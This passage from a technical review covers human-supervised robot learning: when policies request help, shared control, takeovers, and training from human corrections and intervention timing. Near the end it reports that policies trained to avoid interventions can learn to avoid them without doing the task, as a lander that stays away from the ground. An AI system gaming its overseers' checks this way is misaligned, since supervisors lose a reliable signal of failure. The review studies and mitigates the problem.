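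If the scheduler always chose the assistants, it could not detect that the policy had improved, so the software regularly forces the policy to run unassisted for a while. The policy passes this probe if the gripper makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it. Several passes in a row lengthen the next probe, and a large deviation shortens it.

The full method had an average success rate of 89.67%, compared with 83.67% for both HIL-SERL and the earlier UniIntervene. While the robot learned to transfer a ring, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from zero to 88%. Learning when to use each controller helped, but having a competent assistant mattered more. On two tasks, choosing controllers at random with fixed probabilities still gave success rates of 75% and 80%, compared with 88% and 85% for the full method, while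 removing CodePolicy reduced success to zero on both.

### Errors that trigger no request

A policy does not ask for help when it is confident in a wrong action. Suppose all the networks in an ensemble mistake the rim of a mug for its handle. They output the same command, so the variance is zero and the arm lifts the mug by its rim without asking for help. The networks can easily make the same mistake because they learned from the same demonstrations and see the same image. The ensemble that missed the sharply turning car in the previous section is another example.

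A learned risk estimate may catch errors that variance misses. The ring experiment partly supports this, since adding the risk test to the novelty test raised unassisted success from 49 to 73 runs in 100. But with the risk test alone, the robot failed in 8 of 20 runs even though a person was available to help, and in its successful runs it asked for help only about once every three runs. Hoque and colleagues advise trusting the risk estimate only near states in its training data. The full method succeeded in all 20 runs with help available, but a true failure rate of up to about 14% is compatible with that result.

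Better training wouldn't fix every case, because an accurate estimate can still measure the wrong thing. ThriftyDAgger defines risk as the chance of not reaching the goal. If the arm spills coffee on the laptop and then puts the mug on the shelf, this path carries no risk unless the engineers' definition of success rules out spills. UniIntervene checks for stalled progress, so it may not respond to the tilted mug while the arm moves steadily towards the shelf. Deng and colleagues also acknowledge that a poorly calibrated value estimate can trigger recovery too early or too late.

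The probes in UniIntervene++ are a better check in one respect, because they test the policy by running it instead of relying on its estimate of itself. But they can still miss an obvious failure, because their conditions concern only the gripper's path. In one ring-transfer run, a competing method closed the gripper without catching the ring and then followed the usual path anyway. A policy that did the same during a probe could pass.

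The other reply is that a person can always override the robot, but this works only if someone is watching. Lin and colleagues sensibly keep human takeover as a separate safety measure outside the scheduler. However, a supervisor who does other work between requests will miss an error the robot makes confidently, because the robot doesn't ask for help. A supervisor who watches constantly might catch it, but attention tends to fade over long uneventful watches, and robot gating then saves only the effort of steering. Supervisors can catch more of these errors only by watching more, which takes up the time robot gating was supposed to free.

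### One supervisor and several robots

Robot gating is most useful when one person is responsible for several robots and can't watch them all closely. Hoque and colleagues asked 10 people to supervise three simulated robots on the ring task for 350 control steps. Participants played a card-matching game between the robots' requests for help, except with HG-DAgger, when they watched all three robots continuously.

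| Method | Tasks completed by the three robots | Card pairs found | Mean idle steps per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | No card game | Not reported |
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 17.7 | 38.4 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 20.9 | 37.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 33.0 | 25.8 |

ThriftyDAgger did better than HG-DAgger, which requires continuous watching, even though ThriftyDAgger's supervisors were also playing cards. Participants found HG-DAgger more frustrating and mentally demanding, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of following three robots at once. The robots were simulated, so they could wait for help without anything going wrong, and a missed error led only to a failed attempt. The study is therefore much stronger evidence about productivity than about preventing damage.

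Robots have to wait when several need help at the same time. Suppose each of n robots needs help for a fraction p of the time, and assume that these needs are independent. The chance that no robot needs help at a given moment is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance that exactly one does is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The remaining probability is the chance that two or more need help:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

| Number of robots | p = 5% | p = 10% | p = 20% |
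|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7% | 2.8% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 2.3% | 8.1% | 26.3% |
| 10 | 8.6% | 26.4% | 62.4% |
| 20 | 26.4% | 60.8% | 93.1% |

If each of n robots independently needs help with probability p, then when one needs help, the chance that at least one other does too is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. With p = 10%, that chance is 19% for three robots and 61% for ten.

The user study gives a rough check of the formula. Three robots ran for 350 steps each, or 1,050 robot-steps in total. With ThriftyDAgger, people controlled about 179 of these, the policy controlled 793, and the robots were idle for 77, or 7%. Excluding idle steps, each robot needed a person about 18% of the time. If the robots needed help independently, as the formula assumes, they would be idle only about 3% of the time. One reason for the gap is that the formula ignores how queues build up. A robot that has to wait still needs the same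 amount of help afterwards, so it may keep the next robot waiting too.

Independence is also doubtful when all the robots run the same policy. If the lights in a warehouse dim, every robot may need help at once. In the extreme case, ten robots with p = 10% always need help at the same time. Two or more then need help 10% of the time, compared with 26% if they were independent, but all ten are waiting whenever it happens.

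*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) considers several supervisors overseeing a larger number of robots. The software ranks the robots by a priority score and assigns supervisors to those at the top. The ranking depends on the same kinds of estimate as robots' requests for help, so a robot that is confidently wrong would rank near the bottom.

Whether a queue is tolerable depends on what the robot can do while it waits. If each intervention takes exactly 20 seconds, a robot that asks at a random moment during another's intervention waits 10 seconds on average. A robot arm holding a box can usually stop for that long, but a delivery robot in the middle of a road can't, so it needs a safe fallback that works without a person.

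### Sharing control without a full takeover

A person and a policy can also control the robot at the same time. The simplest way is to blend their commands:

u = (1 − a) u_H + a u_R.

Here u_H is the human's command, u_R is the robot's, and a is the robot's share of control, between 0 and 1. HG-DAgger's gate allows only a = 0 or a = 1. With a = 0.7, if the human commands 10 centimetres per second to the left and the policy commands 10 to the right, the arm moves right at 4 centimetres per second.

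Blending helps most when the person knows what to do and the robot can do it more precisely, as when someone steers an arm with a joystick. The robot first has to infer the person's goal. Suppose a mug and a bowl are on the table, and the software initially assigns each a 50% probability of being the goal. The person then pushes the joystick in a direction that is four times as likely if they want the mug than if they want the bowl. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the mug rises to 80%, and a second such push raises it to 94%. As the probability rises, the software can give the robot a larger share of control so that it handles the final alignment. But if the inferred goal is wrong, that larger share weakens the person's corrections.

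Averaging can also turn two good commands into a bad one. If the person steers 20 degrees left around a post and the policy steers 20 degrees right, an equal blend drives straight into the post. A stop command has to bypass the blend, because otherwise a robot moving at 20 centimetres per second with a = 0.7 slows only to 14 when the person commands zero.

*Compliant Residual DAgger* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) lets a person add small corrections while the policy keeps full control of the main movement. The person pushes on a handle near the gripper. A controller makes the arm give way like a spring with a stiffness of about 1,000 newtons per metre, so a steady push of 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water, moves it about one centimetre off the policy's path. The person can feel where the policy is moving the arm and how large the correction is. A button on the handle marks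 when each correction starts and ends, and a sensor records the forces.

The corrections train a small second policy, which adds its output to that of the original policy. The original policy plans once a second from camera images, while the second runs 50 times a second and also uses the force readings. The training data include moments without a correction, labelled as zero, so that the second policy learns when to add nothing. With 50 corrected runs per task, the method improved success by more than 50% on two tasks, flipping up books on a shelf and fitting a belt around two pulleys. It also did better than retraining or fine-tuning the original policy on the same amount of correction data.

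The spring also limits what the supervisor can do. Moving the arm 10 centimetres off its path would take about 100 newtons, and the policy keeps running throughout. This works for small corrections, such as lowering a gripper that is slightly too high above a book, but if the arm is carrying a mug over a laptop, the supervisor needs to stop it or take over fully.

### Jumps at takeover, and handing control back

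A full takeover can make the robot move abruptly. Suppose the arm copies the position of the supervisor's hand, and the hand is 12 centimetres from the gripper at the moment of takeover. At 50 commands per second, the arm would have to move at 6 metres per second to reach the hand's position within one control step.

The contact force can also jump when a person takes over. A robot pressing a book against a shelf needs a steady force, and Xu and colleagues point out that a person rarely reproduces it immediately. With the spring stiffness they use, a one-centimetre error in the commanded position changes the force by about 10 newtons, enough to drop the book or shove it. Small corrections avoid this because the policy keeps supplying its part of the force.

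The problem is worst on a humanoid robot, where the operator has to match a whole body and two hands. In *ROVE* (2026), a training method for humanoids, the supervisor pauses the policy when a failure looks likely. A second person, wearing a motion-capture suit and a headset that shows the robot's view, copies the robot's pose as closely as possible. The supervisor then switches control to this operator, and a filter smooths out the remaining difference. Spreading a 12-centimetre gap over half a second, for example, would reduce the average speed to 24 centimetres per second, but the robot would not be quite where the operator wants it during that time.

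Even skilled operators hesitate after the switch, pull their hands back, or need a while to get used to the robot's position. A policy that imitates everything recorded during the takeover learns these movements too. In the *ROVE* experiments, HG-DAgger performed worse than the policy trained only on demonstrations, both at erasing a whiteboard and at putting bread in a toaster, and the robot often hesitated. The takeover also can't correct a fast error because of the pause. If the bread is already slipping, the supervisor only has time to stop the robot.

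Ingelhag, Munkeby and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training*, avoid the jump in position by sending velocities to the robot. The robot copies the movement of the operator's hand-held controller, so the controller can start anywhere. Pressing a trigger immediately overrides the policy, and releasing it hands control back. The software keeps a short record of recent images and robot positions, and saves it with the new demonstration when the operator takes over. This preserves the lead-up to the error, but without human commands for what the robot should have done at the time.

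The task was to scoop rice from one bowl to another for 45 seconds. A policy trained on 40 full demonstrations moved 19.8 grams on average, while one trained on 20 full demonstrations and 20 takeovers moved 35.4. With 60 recordings, the gap narrowed to 41.0 grams against 49.2, which could be chance with 10 trials per policy. The 60 recordings that included takeovers lasted 466 seconds in total, compared with 869 for the full demonstrations, but the 466 seconds exclude the time the operator spent watching the policy and waiting to step in.

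Ingelhag and colleagues let the operator decide when to return control to the robot. ThriftyDAgger and AIM instead compare the supervisor's commands with what the policy would have done, and return control only when the two are close. This check can catch a confidently wrong policy, because during an intervention the software has the right action to compare with. But if the person and the policy both happen to move the arm straight up for a moment, control may return to a policy that still can't distinguish the rim of the mug from its handle.

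## Learning from what the person does after taking over

Suppose the supervisor takes over the arm just as the mug begins to tilt. At the next control step, the camera shows the mug hanging by its rim. The policy would have moved the gripper 2 centimetres towards the shelf. The supervisor moves it 2 centimetres down instead, to put the mug back on the table and grip it by the handle. The software stores the image, the downward command and a flag showing that a person gave it.

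HG-DAgger gives this corrective action the same weight as any other step in its training data. Later methods differ in how much weight they give it and in whether they train the policy to copy it.

### Copying corrections with extra weight

Corrections usually make up a small part of the log, but they cluster at the hardest moments. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, call these moments bottlenecks. At a bottleneck only a narrow sequence of actions works, as when a robot lowers a coffee pod into its holder. Their method, Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), trains on the policy's own steps as well as the person's. Each policy step counts once, and each corrective action counts α times, where

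α = number of policy steps / number of corrective steps.

The two groups then have equal total weight. In practice, the software draws half of every training batch from each group.

Mandlekar and colleagues argue that a policy retrained without its own steps, as in HG-DAgger, can change so much that it starts making different mistakes in situations where nobody has corrected it yet. Including those steps in training keeps the next version close to the current one, so it still reaches the situations for which corrections exist.

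The test of IWR used a simulated arm, with remote operators who watched through a web browser and steered by moving a smartphone. One task was to thread a rod through a ring, and the other was to load a coffee machine and close its lid. Each operator started with 30 demonstrations. Three rounds of interventions followed, each ending when the new corrections amounted to about a third of the original data. For comparison, the operators also recorded an equal amount of extra data in the form of full demonstrations.

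| Method | Threading | Coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| First policy, from 30 demonstrations | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| Extra full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| All steps, equal weight | 74.7% | Not tested |
| IWR | 87.3% | 87.5% |

The weighting seems to matter more than which corrections were collected. When Mandlekar and colleagues applied IWR to the data they had collected with HG-DAgger, the policies succeeded 87.3% of the time at threading and 85.6% at the coffee machine, about as often as with the data collected using IWR. All these figures come from the best checkpoint of each training run, which inflates the results for every method, and the threading data came from a single operator.

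One weakness of IWR is that it also copies the policy steps that made the takeover necessary. The policy would learn to put the mug down, but also to lift it by the rim.

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, remove those steps. Their system, Sirius, sorts the log into four classes: demonstrations, corrections, the last 15 policy steps before each takeover, and all other policy steps. Let P(c) be the share of the log that belongs to class c, and P*(c) the share that the engineers want that class to have in training. Each step then gets the weight

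w = P*(c) / P(c).

Corrections get a target share of one half, and the steps just before a takeover get zero. Demonstrations keep their original share, and the other policy steps take up the rest. (The formula therefore works only if demonstrations make up less than half of the log.)

Here are both schemes applied to an invented log of 10,000 steps, with the weights scaled to average 1:

| Class | Steps | Weight in IWR | Weight in Sirius |
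|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 2,000 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Corrections | 1,000 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Policy steps just before a takeover | 500 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Other policy steps | 6,500 | 0.56 | 0.46 |

The downward command with the mug counts five times in both IWR and Sirius. IWR groups demonstrations with policy steps, so the demonstrations lose almost half their weight. Sirius preserves that weight because the early policies behave worse than the demonstrator.

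Sirius did better than IWR on two simulated tasks and on two real ones, fitting gears onto shafts and packing coffee pods. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues report gains over the best earlier methods of 8% in simulation and 27% on the real arm. The real-robot figures come from one training run per method, 32 trials and a single operator per task. In simulation, the policies did best when corrections made up half of the training data. A larger share left too little variety in the rest of the data.

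The team also limited the memory to 500 recorded runs, from totals of more than 3,000 on one simulated task and 1,600 on the other. Discarding the runs with the fewest interventions worked at least as well as keeping everything, and training converged twice as fast, but discarding the runs with the most interventions did not work as well.

However, a policy that copies corrections is limited by the supervisor's skill. If the supervisor puts the mug down, fumbles and takes 12 seconds to grip it again, the policy learns to take 12 seconds too, even if turning the wrist would have taken only three. Such fumbling is common. By the measure used in *Q-OIL*, an average correction left the robot about three times as many steps from the goal as the best action would have.

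### Corrections as experience

HIL-SERL (Luo et al., 2025) stores the downward command as one step of experience, which records what the robot sensed, what it did, what reward it received and what it sensed next. The policy is not required to copy the correction. The reward is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise, so this step receives a reward of 0.

A network called the critic estimates Q(s, a), the same discounted chance of success that ThriftyDAgger uses to measure risk. Its training target for each stored step is

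y = r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and π(s′) is the action the policy would take there. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.98 and the critic gives the state with the mug safely on the table a value of 0.6. The target for the downward command is then 0.59. If the policy's own move leads to a state worth 0.2, its target is 0.20. Training shifts the policy towards the actions with the highest Q, so the downward command wins for now. If the robot later tries turning its wrist and the critic rates that at 0.7, the policy will drop the correction in favour of the better move.

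Two programs run at once. One operates the robot and stores each step in a replay buffer, including the steps a person controlled. The other trains the critic and the policy, and regularly sends the updated policy to the robot. Half of each training batch comes from the replay buffer and half from a separate store of demonstrations. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, ran this pipeline on a six-jointed arm with 20 demonstrations per task and compared it with their extension of it, PACT.

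| Task | HIL-SERL success | HIL-SERL training time | PACT success | PACT training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a toaster lever | 85.0% | 23 min | 95.0% | 21 min |
| Insert a block into a slot | 73.0% | 52 min | 90.0% | 30 min |
| Pick a banana from a plate of food | 67.0% | 75 min | 95.0% | 47 min |
| Move an aubergine to a plate | 55.0% | 111 min | 70.0% | 95 min |
| Move a part from one peg to another | 10.0% | 143 min | 62.5% | 122 min |

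HIL-SERL averaged 58% here, well below its averages in the UniIntervene and UniIntervene++ experiments, which used other tasks. All these figures come from researchers proposing competing methods, so they may understate what HIL-SERL can do with careful tuning and more time.

PACT addresses a flaw in how the critic credits earlier actions for a later success. Suppose the supervisor rescues the mug and puts it on the shelf 50 steps after the bad grasp. The final reward can then add as much as 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36 to the value of the grasp, even though the grasp nearly ruined the attempt.

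To limit this, PACT compares the critic's value for the person's command at the first step of each takeover with its value for the command the policy would have given. If the critic gives the policy's command the higher value, contradicting the person's judgement, PACT subtracts the difference from the targets of the bad stretch before the takeover. A separate term pulls the policy towards the person's command and away from the rejected one.

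On those bad stretches, HIL-SERL's critic overestimated the eventual return by 0.02 to 0.11 on average, while PACT's critic underestimated it by 0.04 to 0.15. PACT's error was larger in four of the five tasks. But the return in these runs includes the person's rescue, so the estimates of a critic for a policy that has to work alone should be somewhat lower. The success rates are better evidence that the change helped.

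### Marking corrections as good

Large pretrained policies can also learn from corrections through RECAP, the method used by π*0.6, a vision-language-action model that Physical Intelligence described in 2025. The policy still learns by imitation, but the software labels each action chunk in the training data as good or bad and adds that label to the written instruction, so the policy learns what both kinds of action look like. When the robot works alone, the software adds the "good" label to the instruction. *ROVE* recreated RECAP on a humanoid robot for comparison.

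For the policy's own chunks, the label depends on the advantage, which measures how much better things went than the critic expected:

advantage = rewards during the chunk + V(state after) − V(state before).

V is the critic's estimate of future reward from a state. In the humanoid experiments, each step has a reward of −1, so V is roughly minus the number of steps left, with an extra penalty for failure. If V rises from −100 to −70 during a chunk of 16 steps, the advantage is −16 − 70 + 100 = 14, because the robot made 30 steps' worth of progress in 16. If V stays at −100, the advantage is −16.

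RECAP skips this calculation for corrections and labels them all good, so the downward command is labeled good whatever the critic's estimate. This makes sense when the supervisor is skilled and the critic is still poor, because the critic's errors can't cause a good correction to be labeled bad. But if the supervisor holds the mug still for 16 steps while deciding what to do, that pause is labeled good too.

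ROVE labels a chunk as good only if it is in the top 30% by advantage, whether the person or the robot was in control. Clumsy and clean recoveries often start from similar positions, and an ordinary critic would learn their average value. ROVE's training loss penalises underestimates more than overestimates, which moves V towards the better recoveries in the data. With the loss parameter at 0.9, an underestimate counts nine times as much as an overestimate of the same size. The critic can also learn from videos of people doing the task with their own hands, because V depends on images and the instruction but not on robot commands.

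Over three rounds, ROVE's success rate rose from 45.0% to 80.0% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster. ROVE also did better on average than the recreated RECAP. The two methods differed in how they trained their critics as well as how they labelled corrections, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the labels contributed.

ROVE places a large penalty at the point where the operator's awkward first movements end, so that those movements don't look like a good recovery. In another test, moving the penalty to the start of the takeover cut success on the whiteboard task from 65% to 50% when both versions used the same long planning horizon. The paper reports a loss of 30 percentage points, but half of that comes from the longer horizon. With 20 trials each, the remaining gap is 13 successes versus 10, which could easily be chance.

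### A bonus that stays with the correction

Q-OIL rewards the policy for trying what the person did, without requiring it to keep doing so. Every step under the person's control earns a small bonus b on top of the task reward. But a critic passes rewards back to earlier steps, so the bonus can end up rewarding the mistake that led the person to take over.

*Q-OIL* solves this with two critics. Let I be 1 if the person controlled the step and 0 otherwise, and let a′ be the policy's action in the next state. The training targets are

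task critic: y = r + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

optimistic critic: y = r + bI + γ Q_task(s′, a′).

Both critics estimate future value using Q_task, which never includes a bonus. The policy learns to maximize the optimistic critic's estimate, and a small additional term in its objective trains it to copy the corrections directly.

With b = 0.025, γ = 0.99 and a next state valued at 0.6, the downward command has a target of 0.594 in the task critic and 0.619 in the optimistic one. One step earlier, the policy was still in control and lifting the mug by its rim. At that step, I is 0 and the look-ahead contains no bonus, so the bad lift has the same target in both critics.

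With a single critic, the bonuses from a 30-step takeover could add up to 0.025 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99²⁹) ≈ 0.65, compared with 1 for completing the task. As the policy became more like the corrections, the critic would add more of this sum to the values of the states before the takeover, and training would favour getting into trouble. In a 20-by-20 grid world, a single critic inflated the values of every square the robot had visited, and the policy got stuck. In simulated robot tasks, the two-critic version worked about equally well with any bonus from 0.01 to 0.5, while a single critic did worse as the bonus grew.

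One person then supervised a real robot arm on three tasks: putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. Q-OIL's success rates were 10% to 50% higher than those of the other reinforcement-learning methods, with almost 30% less human control.

The hardest tests used two robot arms. The researchers tuned a large pretrained policy on 25 demonstrations per task, froze it, and trained a small second policy to adjust the first one's commands. The best baseline, BC+RL, copies corrections and also learns from task reward. It is equivalent to Q-OIL with the bonus set to zero, so comparing the two mostly isolates the bonus's effect.

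| Task | BC+RL | Q-OIL | Test runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 0% | 50% | 30 |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker | 30% | 70% | 10 |

Both methods improved greatly at the first stage, picking up the bottle or handing over the tube. They differed at the hard stage, where the robot had to stretch the pocket open or pour the beans. A gap of fifteen successes to none is too large to be luck in the test runs, but seven to three could be. Repeated tests of one trained policy also don't measure how much results would vary between training runs.

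The bonus should affect the policy less as takeovers become rarer, because fewer steps in the replay buffer will include it. The experiments were too short for its effect to disappear. In the bottle task, the person controlled 18% of the training steps, so the bonus was still affecting the policy at the end.

Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, vary the influence of each correction instead. Their software stores the person's command a_p together with the policy's rejected command a_w. While the ordinary reinforcement learning continues, an extra term in the policy's training loss,

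β(s) × (‖a − a_p‖ − ‖a − a_w‖),

pulls the policy's current action a towards the person's command and away from the rejected one. The weight β(s) comes from another network. In states where a person intervened, its training target is σ(Q(s, a_p) − Q(s, a)), where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In states from the policy's own runs, training pushes β towards zero.

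If the critic rates the person's command 0.4 above the policy's, the target for β is 0.60. If it rates them equally, the target is 0.50. With a maximum reward of 1, the difference can hardly exceed 1 in either direction, so the target stays between about 0.27 and 0.73. A correction therefore still has some influence even when the critic rates the policy's action higher.

On a task of pressing a bell from above, OHP-RL succeeded every time, compared with 76% of the time when β was fixed at 0.5. A version that always used 0.5 as the target for β in intervention states but still pushed β down elsewhere also succeeded every time, though more slowly. Much of the benefit may therefore come from weakening the pull in situations the policy already handles alone.

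The other two tasks were harder:

| Method | Push a ball | Move a sandbag |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 26% | 12% |
| HIL-SERL | 36% | 16% |
| SILRI | 46% | 66% |
| OHP-RL | 70% | 68% |

SILRI trains a second policy to imitate the corrections and keeps the main policy close to it. This method worked nearly as well as OHP-RL on the sandbag task, so imitating corrections can be effective within reinforcement learning.

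### Demonstrations to copy or hints to explore

Whether to copy a correction depends first on how good it is. *Q-OIL* varied the quality of corrections by simulating supervisors of different skill. HG-DAgger was competitive with the more elaborate methods when the supervisor always succeeded at the task. Q-OIL had its largest lead with the weakest supervisors, who succeeded in 42% to 58% of their own attempts.

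A correction that keeps the robot safe can also be a poor demonstration of the task. Mo and colleagues repeated the sandbag task with interventions that moved the arm away from danger but didn't return it to a useful path. SILRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, while OHP-RL's fell from 68% to 52%. Similarly, a supervisor might rightly jerk the mug away from the laptop, but a policy that copied the motion wouldn't learn to put the mug on the shelf.

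Exploration also helps when a task has several good solutions. If the policy has learned to approach the mug from the left and the supervisor always approaches from the right when correcting it, copying both can produce a policy that wavers between them. Reinforcement learning can settle on whichever approach earns more reward.

But learning through exploration takes time. In the Q-OIL experiments, four people supervised simulated robots for 8,000 to 12,000 steps per run. HIL-SERL failed to learn the tasks in that time, while HG-DAgger made at least some progress. The robot also has to fail sometimes so that the critic can learn to recognize failure. When Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues applied a standard reinforcement-learning method to the log from Sirius, it had trouble learning useful values. Their supervisors had rescued every attempt, so every recorded run ended in success. Weighted copying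 is the better choice for a log without failures.

Copying the person's actions can also preserve preferences that the reward leaves out. In the bell task, the reward depended only on whether the bell was pressed, and policies trained without the person's preferences tended to rush in and move sideways close to the bell, which risks knocking it over. Similarly, a careful supervisor's corrections would teach the policy to keep the mug away from the laptop, even if the reward depended only on whether the mug reached the shelf.

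Copying is therefore the better default when the supervisor is skilled, the controls are easy to use, and failures have serious consequences or the reward is incomplete. Exploration is better when corrections are clumsy and the robot can practise easily and detect success reliably. Most of the stronger methods combine the two. Q-OIL still copies corrections a little, and OHP-RL's success on the bell fell from 100% to 34% without reinforcement learning. Engineers can also use each in a different setting. The arm could explore new grips with an empty mug on a bare table, then stay close to the supervisor's corrections when there is coffee in the mug and a laptop nearby.

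## Learning from when the person takes over, and the cost of delay

When the supervisor takes over the arm to rescue the mug, the log records the person's commands and the step at which the takeover began. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats the corrected movement and the fact that the person intervened as separate sources of information. A takeover suggests that the steps just before it were bad. If the person watches for a minute without touching the controls, the robot's behaviour during that minute was probably acceptable.

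The timing of a takeover can be useful even when the correction is poor. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A policy that copies the driver learns to brake hard, but one trained to avoid takeovers can learn to keep its distance from the start.

### Classifying the steps before a takeover

Spencer and colleagues developed Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) in papers from 2020 and 2022. Their software labels the steps in a short window before each takeover as bad, and policy steps that did not lead to a takeover as good. It then trains a network to tell the two apart. The network's output is a cost c(s, a), which is high for actions that resemble the bad steps. As Zhu and colleagues describe it, the policy then minimises two things together:

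policy loss = cloning error on the person's commands + learned cost of the policy's own actions.

The first term is ordinary imitation. The second lets the policy learn from steps at which nobody gave a command. HG-DAgger leaves these steps out of its training data.

According to *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), EIL counts states as bad from shortly before the person takes over until shortly before they hand control back. People react late, so they spend the first part of a takeover getting out of trouble. The states they pass through are worth avoiding, even if their commands are the right way to leave them.

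### Takeovers as the reward

RLIF, short for reinforcement learning from intervention feedback, needs no task reward. The reward is

r = −1 for the step just before a takeover, and r = 0 for every other step.

An ordinary critic then passes the penalty back to earlier steps. With a discount factor of 0.98, a step that always leads to a takeover 10 steps later has a value of about −0.82. The replay buffer also holds the steps the person controlled, but the policy is not explicitly trained to copy them.

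Luo and colleagues tested this in simulation with deliberately unskilled supervisors. Each supervisor had a policy for choosing commands and a separate value function for judging the robot. If the supervisor's command scored higher than the robot's under the value function by more than a margin δ, the supervisor stepped in with a fixed high probability, such as 95%. For comparison, other supervisors stepped in at random. The table shows results for the weakest supervisor on each task, scaled so that a reference expert scores 100.

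| Task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF | RLIF with random timing | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate a pen in a robot hand | About 10 | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 |
| Walk on two legs | About 20 | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 |
| Hop on one leg | About 15 | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 |

The drop in performance with random timing shows that when the person intervened carried useful information. Timing can't account for all of the performance, though, because the hopping policy still reached 75.1 with random timing. RLIF also worked with a person supervising a physical robot arm. It learned to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 millimetres of tolerance in six rounds, or about 20 minutes, and then succeeded every time.

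The theory behind RLIF explains how a policy can outdo its supervisor. Let V\* be the value of the best possible policy, V_exp the value of the supervisor's own behaviour, and V_ref the value of the policy the supervisor has in mind when judging the robot. Then

shortfall of RLIF ≤ min(V\* − V_ref, V\* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor and ε measures how often the learned policy's actions differ from the supervisor's or the reference policy's. The matching bound for DAgger has only V\* − V_exp in place of the minimum. Someone who fumbles with the controls but knows a bad grip when they see one has a low V_exp and a high V_ref, and RLIF benefits from the second. The bound loosens as δ grows, so a tolerant supervisor teaches less. In a further test, Luo and colleagues made the supervisor's value function less accurate, and the trained policies got worse.

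A more basic problem is that a robot can avoid takeovers without doing its job. For example, an arm can avoid tilting the mug over a laptop by never picking up the mug. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows this failure in a simulated lunar lander. A supervising program stopped the lander only when it was descending too fast near the ground, so the RLIF policy learned to stay away from the ground.

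They show this is a general problem. If a supervisor objects to every action that differs from the best one, only the best policy avoids all interventions. But if the supervisor objects only to a single bad action in a single state, a vast number of policies avoid interventions, and most of them are useless. Real supervisors are somewhere in between, and are often much stricter when something could break.

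Their remedy, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), keeps the new policy close to the one the robot started with. Let φ(s, a) be the probability of an intervention. RIFT maximises the discounted sum of

−φ(s, a) − ω KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the starting policy, ω is a small weight, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the starting policy reaches for the mug with probability 0.9 and does nothing with probability 0.1, and neither choice triggers an intervention. A new policy that always does nothing has a divergence of ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.3, while one that always reaches has ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.1. The second term therefore favours reaching, and the lander trained this way did land.

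RIFT needs a starting policy that already contains some information about the task. When Pronovost and colleagues started from a policy trained only to avoid interventions, RIFT barely changed its success rate of nearly 50%. All their supervisors were simulated, so the experiments don't show how informative real people's interventions are.

Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, keep the task reward and add a small penalty for takeovers. They freeze a policy cloned from 20 demonstrations and train a second policy to adjust its commands. If t is the last step before a takeover, the reward i steps earlier becomes

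r̃ = r − λρⁱ, for i = 0, 1, …, I − 1.

With the paper's settings of λ = 0.05, ρ = 0.6 and I = 3, the last three steps before a takeover are penalized 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018, counting back from the takeover. Earlier steps are penalized less because they are less likely to have caused it. The penalty applies only to the first two takeovers in a run, so it totals at most about 0.2. Success earns a reward of 10, so an arm that avoided takeovers by doing little would lose far more reward than it saved.

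Even this small penalty helped on an easy peg-insertion task. The full method reached 100% success in 8 minutes, compared with 92% after 30 minutes without the penalty, when the person still had to keep intervening. The corrections mattered more. When Iavorskaia and colleagues removed the term that trains the robot to copy them, success was only 20%. They ran this comparison on one task, so the size of the effect on other tasks is uncertain.

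### Modelling the decision to take over

EIL, RLIF and Res-HIL all use a fixed rule to turn a takeover into a label or penalty. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, instead model why a person takes over. They assume that the person compares what they would do with what they expect the robot to do, and intervenes if the difference is worth the effort:

P(takeover) = Φ(Q(s, a_H) − average Q(s, a′) − c).

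Here a_H is the action the person would take, a′ ranges over the actions they expect from the robot, and c is the effort of intervening. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. A model of this form is called a probit model.

Suppose c = 1. If the robot is about to tip a full mug, the person's action may be better by 2, so the chance of a takeover is Φ(1) ≈ 84%. If the mug is empty, the same movement does less harm, so the difference may be only 0.5, and the chance is Φ(−0.5) ≈ 31%.

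Q is unknown, so MILE models the probability that a person chooses an action as growing exponentially with the action's Q value. The difference between two actions' Q values then equals the difference between the log probabilities that the person would choose them. The policy network estimates those probabilities. A second network, used only during training, estimates what the person expects the robot to do.

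The training loss is the average of two parts. Let p be the predicted chance of a takeover, and let ν be 1 if the person took over and 0 if not:

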